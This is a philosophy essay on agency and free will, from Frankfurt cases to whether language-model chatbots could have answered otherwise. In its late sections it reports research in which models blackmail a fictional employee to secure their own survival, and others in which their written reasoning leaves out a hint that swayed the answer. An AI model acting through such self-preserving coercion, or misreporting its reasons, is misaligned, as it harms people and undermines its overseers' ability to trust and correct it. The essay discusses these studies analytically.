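Randolph Clarke thinks Steward's argument relies on one meaning of "settle" when there are several. His *Agency and Incompatibilism* gives the example of four dominoes in a row. The fall of the third can settle whether the fourth falls, even if the fourth was certain to fall as soon as someone pushed the first.

Steward had allowed for this use of the word, but said that an event can't settle something *at a particular time* if it was already settled. Clarke answers with an example in which he reads about the Kennedy assassination and then makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes. He had not made up his mind before, even if the past and the laws had always guaranteed that he would come to this conclusion. Clarke sees no contradiction, because making up one's mind is one kind of settling and being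 guaranteed by the past and the laws is another.

Clarke suggests that when we say something is up to someone, we often mean that it depends on whether she exercises powers she can either exercise or not. In this sense, the walker's choice of path can be up to her in a deterministic world. The past guarantees that she will go right, but only by leading her to compare the paths and prefer the one on the right.

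Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, accepts that adding "at a particular time" doesn't remove the ambiguity. She says it is an empirical question which kind of settling belongs to our concept of an agent, and that her case rests partly on developmental psychology. Nichols found that children think people, unlike objects, could have done something else, but this evidence doesn't seem strong enough to decide the question.

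Sean Clancy proposed a definition of settling that is compatible with determinism in *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling*. It says that a question is unsettled if its answer depends on some agent's mental states. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, objects that it can be unsettled whether an atom will decay, which has nothing to do with agents. But she suggests a better version on the compatibilist's behalf. An agent settles a question at a certain time if

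- the answer depends on her mental states at that time,
- it doesn't depend on anyone's mental states after that, and
- from then on, the answer is fixed.

By this definition, the walker settles which path she takes. If she had rated the paths differently at the fork, she would have gone left. Once she has gone right, nothing anyone thinks can change which path she took.

Steward still doesn't think this is enough for agency. She discusses Clancy's example of Rufus, who is deciding whether to catch a bus. He wants to save money on petrol but doesn't like travelling with other people. If his attitudes and other inner conditions determine that he gets on the bus, Steward sees nothing left for Rufus himself to do. A compatibilist can reply that Rufus himself weighs the savings against his dislike of travelling with others, just as Drescher's computer really does add.

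### The intervener who does nothing

John Locke described a man who wakes up in a room with someone he has longed to see. He is happy to stay and doesn't know that the door is locked. He can't leave, but Alvarez points out that he could still *choose* to leave, even if he then managed only to rattle the door.

Harry Frankfurt designed a case meant to remove this choice as well. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He starts with Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible for the action. But if he acts only for his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, even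 though he would otherwise have given in to the threat.

Someone could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example:

1. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not interfere.
2. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. For example, he may have noticed that Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.
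3. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against the action, he will make him decide to do it and then do it. He might use hypnosis or manipulate Jones's brain.
4. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it. Black never interferes.

Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's plan had no influence on what Jones did. We often accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, but only because we assume that it explains why the person acted. Frankfurt would therefore excuse people only if they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise.

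### Does some alternative always remain?

Critics including Robert Kane and David Widerker have raised a dilemma about how Black knows from the twitch what Jones will decide. If the twitch only makes a decision likely, Jones can still decide the other way after Black has chosen not to intervene. If the twitch guarantees the decision, something has determined what Jones will decide before he decides it, and an incompatibilist may not agree that he is responsible. Frankfurt says in a footnote that the twitch need not have deterministic causes. But an incompatibilist could then say that Jones's freedom lies in whatever leads to the twitch.

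Even if Black's method works perfectly, Jones could have shown the other sign, and Black would then have intervened. John Martin Fischer, who defends Frankfurt's conclusion, calls such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) distinguishes the mere possibility that something different will happen from an agent's ability to do something different. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone is not responsible because he has no alternatives. Fischer thinks it would be a kind of alchemy if he became responsible just because he might have blushed involuntarily and set off an intervention.

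William Rowe complained that Fischer had simply defined these alternatives as too weak. Fischer answers that he has given some arguments, and that philosophers sometimes have to rely on judgements that they can't argue for. *Robust Flickers of Freedom* (Robinson 2019) defends a version of the view that the remaining alternatives are enough. A popular form of this view is that Jones is responsible for making the decision *on his own*, since he could have avoided making it that way. This is true, but if Jones has killed someone, most people would blame him for the killing and not just for doing it without Black's help.

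In Steward's example, Gunnar shoots Ridley while a surgeon, Cosser, is ready to activate a device in Gunnar's brain if he hesitates. On her account of agency, if Cosser had used the device, the shooting would have been under Cosser's control, so it would not have been Gunnar's *action*. She concludes that Gunnar could have avoided performing the action he performed. Alvarez similarly denies that making someone's finger move on a trigger counts as making him act.

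Steward agrees with Fischer that some of the alternatives she requires have nothing to do with how much blame someone deserves. She thinks they matter because without them there would be no agent to blame. Her position is consistent, but it will convince only people who already accept her view that acting means settling something that nothing had settled beforehand.

### What the case leaves untouched

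Frankfurt's case seems to show that people can be responsible without being able to do otherwise, but it doesn't follow that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Black has no influence on Jones's decision, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature produce it. Fischer accepts this in *The Importance of Frankfurt-Style Argument*. He argues that the example shows that a lack of alternatives doesn't in itself rule out responsibility, so anyone who thinks determinism rules it out needs a different reason, such as that a determined agent is not the real source of what it does.

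Alternatives can also affect *what* someone is responsible for. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, discusses a man called John who sees a child struggling in the sea. John thinks he could easily save the child but can't be bothered, and the child drowns. In a second version, sharks that John doesn't know about would have eaten him before he reached the child. John seems responsible for failing to save the child only in the version without sharks, though he makes the same decision for the same reasons in both. Fischer answers that John is still responsible for *something* in both versions. For instance, John could be to blame for not trying.

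The case also doesn't settle what a deliberator must believe. Jones doesn't know about Black, so he can deliberate even though only one action is available, like van Inwagen's man who doesn't know that someone has locked him in. But this is no reason to think that anyone can deliberate while *representing* only one action. If Jones knew about Black, he would be more like the man with the two doors.

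Suppose the walker has promised to meet a friend on the left path, but decides to go right because she expects to enjoy that path more. Unknown to her, a stranger would have made her go right if she had been about to choose left. If Frankfurt is correct, she can blame herself for deciding to break her promise, even though she couldn't have gone left. This example suggests that self-blame can make sense when a person does the wrong thing for her own reasons, whereas William James thought it made no sense unless she could have done the right thing.

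### "Ought" and "can"

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". It makes no sense to tell the walker that she ought to fly over the flood. Nor does she have a reason to fly over it, though this would keep her feet dry, because reasons for action count for or against things that an agent can do. This gives another argument that some agents need alternatives:

1. If someone ought to do something, she can do it.
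2. If she ought to refrain from something, she can refrain from it.
3. If she did something wrong, she ought to have refrained from it.
4. So if she did something wrong, she could have refrained.

Most people would say that Jones did something wrong. By this argument, that would mean he could have refrained, but Black made that impossible. Frankfurt's defenders can deny that "ought" always implies "can", or say that Jones is to blame for doing what he *believed* was wrong. They can also say that the "can" in this argument refers only to Jones's own abilities, which Black doesn't affect if he never intervenes.

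Which sense of "can" we use matters a great deal. Taking it to mean "he would have done it if he had chosen to" seems too weak here, as it did for the hypnotised woman. If a phobia of water prevents a man from choosing to go in and save a drowning child, many people would excuse him, even though he would have gone in if he had chosen to.

But metaphysical openness seems too strong a requirement. If "can" required it and determinism were true, it would never be the case that someone ought to do something she isn't going to do. Advice would be correct only when the person was going to follow it. An incompatibilist may accept this result, but it is a serious drawback. When we tell the walker that she ought to go left, we seem to assume only that the path is clear and that she would take it if we convinced her.

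This argument supports a need for alternatives in a weaker sense, and only for agents who can act for or against what they ought to do. A cat that catches a goldfish has done nothing wrong, but it may still be an agent.

### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The definition doesn't mention morality or consciousness. Under it, a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

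To apply the definition, Kenton and colleagues draw a diagram of what influences what. They add a variable for each part to represent the rule that determines how that part behaves. They then change the rule that connects an action to its results. If the rule for choosing the action changes in response, this is evidence that an agent is choosing it.

Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat will keep turning the heater on as the room gets colder, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. As with McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can", whether something counts as an agent depends on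 where we draw the boundary of the system.

The walker is an agent by this definition. If the left path became worth 5 and the right one 3, she would go left, provided she found out about the change before choosing. When a flood changed what going right led to, she still went right because she didn't know about it.

A deterministic system can meet this definition, because the definition is about what the system would do in different circumstances. The system also doesn't have to represent its alternatives. A could/would/should algorithm lists them, but a simpler program could learn by trial and error to repeat whatever has been rewarded. If the rewards changed, it would eventually change its behaviour without ever working out what a different action would do.

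Frankfurt's case is a problem for this definition. With Black ready to intervene, Jones would do the same thing even if the action had different results, as long as Black still wanted him to do it. A simple version of the test would then imply that Jones is not an agent, although he acts for his own reasons and nobody interferes. The natural solution is to apply the test to Jones alone, without Black, but this requires knowing where Jones ends and the rest of the world begins, which is part of what the method was meant to determine.

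### Acting without deliberating

Deliberation requires an agent to represent alternatives, but acting doesn't seem to. The walker still seems to be an agent on mornings when she turns right out of habit, since she steers round puddles and could stop at any moment.

Cohen argues in *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* that an agent settles something only if it has a conscious intention. If he is right, Steward can't easily say that people settle anything when they scratch their heads absent-mindedly, and it is less clear that cats and spiders settle anything. Her account was supposed to cover such cases better than its rivals.

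Alvarez deals with unthinking behaviour by asking how far the person controls it. When a doctor taps someone's knee, the kick is something her leg does, not something she does as an agent. But people can sometimes notice that they are about to smile and stop themselves. Alvarez concludes that there is no sharp line between what a person does and what her body does without her. She leaves open whether other animals have two-way powers.

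Of the three requirements, the ability to do otherwise in a weaker sense fits animals and habits best. We can block a cat's route to the mouse and see whether the cat finds another, even though we can't see whether its route was metaphysically open. We could also test the walker's habit by putting a flood warning at the fork. If she sees it and turns left, her expectations still control her habit.

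If she walks past the sign and into the water, she is behaving more like the thermostat, at least that morning. But she would probably change her habit after getting wet a few times, so she would still count as an agent over a longer period. A frog that flicks its tongue at anything small and dark might never learn to do otherwise. But if catching flies had been bad for frogs, natural selection would have produced different frogs, just as the designers would have produced a different thermostat.

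## Can today's AI systems truly say that they could have acted otherwise?

Suppose the walker asks a chatbot which path to take. It recommends the right-hand one, and when she complains about her wet feet it writes, "I could have recommended the left." The chatbot runs on a large language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to calculate the probability of each possible next word. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. People often write "I could have", so a model will learn to produce the sentence whether or not it is true. So we need to ask both whether the sentence is true of the system and whether the system writes it *because* it is true.

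### The case for saying yes

List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the same three conditions to AI systems as to people. A system has free will if

- it is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires,
- it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and
- those beliefs, desires and intentions control what it does.

The third condition is that the agent's intention makes a difference to the action. For example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" controls her arm if she would not have raised it without that intention, and would also raise it with that intention in similar circumstances.

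List thinks we should decide whether a system meets the conditions by asking what best explains its behaviour. Political scientists explain a vote by saying that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them in the light of her goals and picked one. They therefore assume that she had options. If the best explanation of why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping has the same form, we have good reason to think the car could have stopped. List holds that this is so even though the car runs on deterministic algorithms, because the relevant possibilities are those left open by a system's higher-level states, as he had already argued for people.

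A simple chess computer fails List's test, which credits a system with choices only if explaining it without them is clearly worse. The computer scores every legal move and plays the best one, but we can explain it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next. McCarthy was more generous and attributed simple free will to any program that compares its possible moves. His test seems better here, because whether a program compares moves is a fact about the program, while how hard it is to explain depends partly on who is explaining it. List says that a good explanation is only evidence of what a system is like, but then the chess computer might have alternatives that the simpler explanation leaves out.

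List does not claim that any current system has free will. Maier's *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* had gone a little further in 2023. Maier holds that an agent has free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them, not merely if it is useful to describe it this way. He thinks the description is probably true of a program like AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, because it appears to consider its moves and choose one, as a human player does. One objection is that AlphaZero has only one option because it is programmed. Maier agrees that a calculator isn't free to give different answers to 4 + 4, but he replies that AlphaZero relies on networks shaped by training, and if that counts as programming, our brains are probably programmed too.

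The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes furthest, claiming that two agents built on language models meet all three of List's conditions, as Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports. The agents are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Martela says we have to assume that the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them, but this doesn't show that they have it. Maier points out that it can be useful to describe some things, such as drones, as choosing even though they are not agents.

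### Does a language model choose, or only sample?

Critics often say that these systems have no goals of their own. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that a self-driving car acts only as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. In reply, List says that a system can be inactive between tasks, like a hibernating animal, and still make choices while working. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* sets a higher standard, arguing that strong free will requires an agent to be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which takes consciousness and emotions that current AI lacks.

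*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran language model agents 18 times with no goal and found that each model behaved in characteristic patterns rather than randomly. No agent tried to keep itself running past the end of its session. These agents can act without a task, but a habit that comes from training isn't a goal the agent has chosen.

However, the walker didn't choose to prefer river banks to meadows either, and she is still able to go left. The origin of an agent's goals may affect whether it deserves blame, but it seems to have little to do with whether the agent could have acted otherwise.

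Another objection is that the models don't really choose. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, points out that a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different occasions only because it picks words at random according to their probabilities, and this randomness doesn't make the answer the chatbot's own. Keshet says that models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick the most common conclusion don't choose either, because they don't recognise the alternatives as competing reasons. In his view, the models' words have meaning only for us, like the reading on a thermometer.

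Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make a system more of a chooser. The robot at the fork would be less of one if it tossed a coin instead of comparing the paths. But he also argues that models can't respond to reasons because statistical correlations govern what they do. This doesn't follow, since firing neurons govern what people do and people respond to reasons. We can test whether a chatbot's answer depends on a reason by changing the reason and asking again. To interpret the result, we need to know what we are holding fixed.

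### Three ways it could have answered differently

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the chatbot recommending going right (answer A) and 0.3 to it recommending going left (answer B). A program can pick between them by taking the natural logarithm of each probability, adding a separate random number to each, and choosing the higher total. If these random numbers, called noise, are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, the program will choose A 70% of the time.

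On this occasion, the noise is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins. The table compares this with two ways in which B would have won:

| | Total for A | Total for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | ln 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.26 | ln 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.60 | A |
| Same probabilities, different noise | ln 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.26 | ln 0.3 + 1.3 = 0.10 | B |
| Same noise, different probabilities | ln 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.82 | ln 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.09 | B |

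"It could have answered B" may mean that the same model could have given B to the same question if the random noise had been different. In this sense, the model could have given any answer with a probability above zero, including nonsense that it would produce once in a billion attempts. The claim stops being true if the operator switches off the randomness and always takes the most probable answer, although this doesn't seem to deprive the chatbot of any ability worth having. The claim also doesn't require metaphysical openness, because computers usually produce "random" numbers from a starting number by a fixed rule, and the speaker is letting the starting number vary.

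The sentence can also mean that the model would have answered B, with the same noise, if the question had been different. For example, if the walker had mentioned that it rained heavily overnight, the probabilities might have changed to 0.4 and 0.6. This meaning is the closest to what the walker means at the flood. She could have gone left in the sense that she would have if she had thought it was the better path, and the chatbot could have recommended the left path in the sense that it would have if it had been given a reason to.

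Or it may mean that the model would have answered B if its developers had trained it differently, for example on more reports of hiking accidents. The new probabilities might again be 0.4 and 0.6, so the arithmetic would be the same, but we learn much less from this about the chatbot that gave the advice. Similarly, the walker might have gone left if her parents had brought her up to fear rivers, but that isn't what she regrets. It is also unclear whether "I" would still refer to the same system after enough retraining.

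We have to keep the noise fixed to see how a change in the question or the training affects a single answer. If the chatbot gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, asking it the same question twice with fresh noise will produce different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Someone who added a remark about the weather and got a different answer could easily conclude that the remark changed the answer when the difference was only due to chance.

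### Rewriting a text with the same luck

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, used this method to work out what a model would have written if someone had altered it. Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so they inferred what it could have been from the text. Each word the model picked must have had the highest total, which limits the possible noise values. They drew noise at random from the values that fit, then ran the altered model with it.

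In one experiment, researchers altered GPT2-XL, a small early language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, and generated a counterpart of each with the altered model. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put the museum in Rome, while the rest still put it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, but in its counterpart Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Even sentences unrelated to the Louvre changed by about 10–15%. One different word leads to others because the model picks each word based on everything it has written so far.

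*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate altered versions of students' writing, with control over how closely the new text resembles the original. It also mentions work that uses the method to look for bias in language models.

However, Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two programs can give each answer with the same probability and still differ in what they would have answered. Suppose two such programs each draw a random number between 0 and 1, and both get 0.2. The first lists the answers alphabetically, so A covers the numbers from 0 to 0.7 before the remark about rain and from 0 to 0.4 after it. It answers A both times. The second lists the most probable answer first. It also answers A before the remark, but after the remark B comes first and covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6, so it answers B. Counting answers can't tell us which of these programs we have. We need to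 know how the program uses the random number, and if we don't, "it would have answered B" may have no definite truth value. Ravfogel and colleagues choose the Gumbel method partly because psychologists have long used a similar model of human choice.

### Where does the answer become fixed?

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) investigated at what point in this reasoning the answer stops being open. It cut off the reasoning at a chosen sentence, had the model continue from there many times with new random sampling each time, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

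The researchers tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, on a scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. For each model, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Models often bring back a removed idea, so the researchers kept replacing sentences until the idea was gone from the whole text.

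The reasoning included remarks such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which sound like the model's motive. These remarks were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle, had a larger effect. If one of these models had later written, "I would not have done it if I hadn't wanted to survive", it would probably have been wrong.

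Macar and colleagues also tried to stop the models from blackmailing by adding a sentence to their reasoning that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other reasoning had little effect. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, when the researchers sampled until it wrote something suitable, had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail. So the model could have refrained in a fairly demanding sense, since it would have done so after expressing a doubt that it was capable of producing itself.

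An answer can also become fixed gradually. In another experiment, a smaller DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they found a line of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences it received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

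*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that some sentences have an unusually large influence on the final answer. It also warns that several sentences may each be enough to produce the same answer. In that case, removing any one of them would not change the answer, even though together they determine it.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Other researchers look for the decision in the model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates on the way to each word. They use a probe, a simple formula meant to predict the answer from these numbers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activity just after the instruction "Let's think step by step:", before the model has written anything. They average it over the questions the model goes on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and take the difference between the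 two averages. For a new question, they check which average the activity resembles more.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call on an outside tool. The probe was very accurate before the model acted, and in some cases it worked before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning.

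How early a model's answer can be detected depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a set of fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, a probe could detect the final answer long before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard, multistep science questions, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. Stopping a model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost entirely in answers where the probe also showed a large change, so they weren't just for show.

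In some tasks the decision comes late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can either act or abstain. Probes applied a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning, and again at the end, showed that the decision formed late rather than building up steadily. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a model wrote an explanation that mentioned several possible answers before settling on one. A probe applied before the explanation began was right 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. The study also distinguishes a signal for the final answer from a signal for the word the model is about to write. A probe halfway through may seem to have found a decision when the model is only about to mention one of the candidates.

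Even a probe that predicts a model's choice early may have detected a leaning rather than a decision, as in the experiments that predicted people's choices from their brain activity. Experiments that alter the model's internal activity are better evidence, because they show that the activity the probe detects affects what the model does. Where altering it changed 79% of decisions, the model may have largely decided before it wrote anything. Where altering it changed 7%, either the model had not yet decided or the researchers had altered the wrong activity.

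So we can't assume that a chain of thought is deliberation just because it reads like it. If the chatbot's internal activity had already settled on the right-hand path, and the written comparison would have favoured whichever path it had settled on, the comparison is a justification. The chatbot may still have deliberated, but not in writing. On hard questions, the writing does seem to contribute to the decision, since the answer changes as the reasoning goes on. To find out in a particular case, we can replace part of the comparison, for instance with a statement that the river is high, and see whether the recommendation changes.

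### Does the model know what it would have done?

A model might be able to answer otherwise and still be unable to tell us when it would have. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They trained models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 to answer questions about how they would behave in hypothetical situations, such as whether their reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it was using information outsiders can't learn from its past answers. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed to match. But self-prediction worked only on simple tasks.

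In 2025, Zahra Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested a claim closer to "I would have answered B if you had told me about the rain". They asked models to change a question so that their own answer would be different, then gave them the changed question. Some models struggled to produce a suitable change, and when they did produce one, they often didn't give the answer they had said they would.

The experiment with the professor's hint suggests a reason for such failures. The hint changed the model's answer, but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. If asked what would have changed its answer, the model might well have left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, because Macar and colleagues didn't ask that question. All these models are also well behind today's best, which may describe their own behavior more accurately.

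If a chatbot is reporting something about itself when it writes "I could have said something else", and not just repeating a human phrase, it should write this more readily when its answer could have varied. Suppose it has answered "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, and would do so in every one of a thousand runs however we worded the question. If it then claims it could have said something else just as readily as it did after recommending a path, the claim doesn't depend on how it behaves. The claim might still be true of the recommendation, but only by coincidence.

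A chatbot whose statement tracks its behaviour should say "I could have" mainly where its answer depends on the reasons it receives. It should also be able to name a change that would have led to a different answer, and its statements should change if its developers alter its behaviour. Researchers can check all of this by running the model again with the same noise and a changed question, whereas nobody can send the walker back to the fork. If the chatbot gets these things right only because it has read what chatbots usually do, another model that has read the same things should predict its behaviour equally well. In Binder's comparison, the other model did worse on simple tasks.
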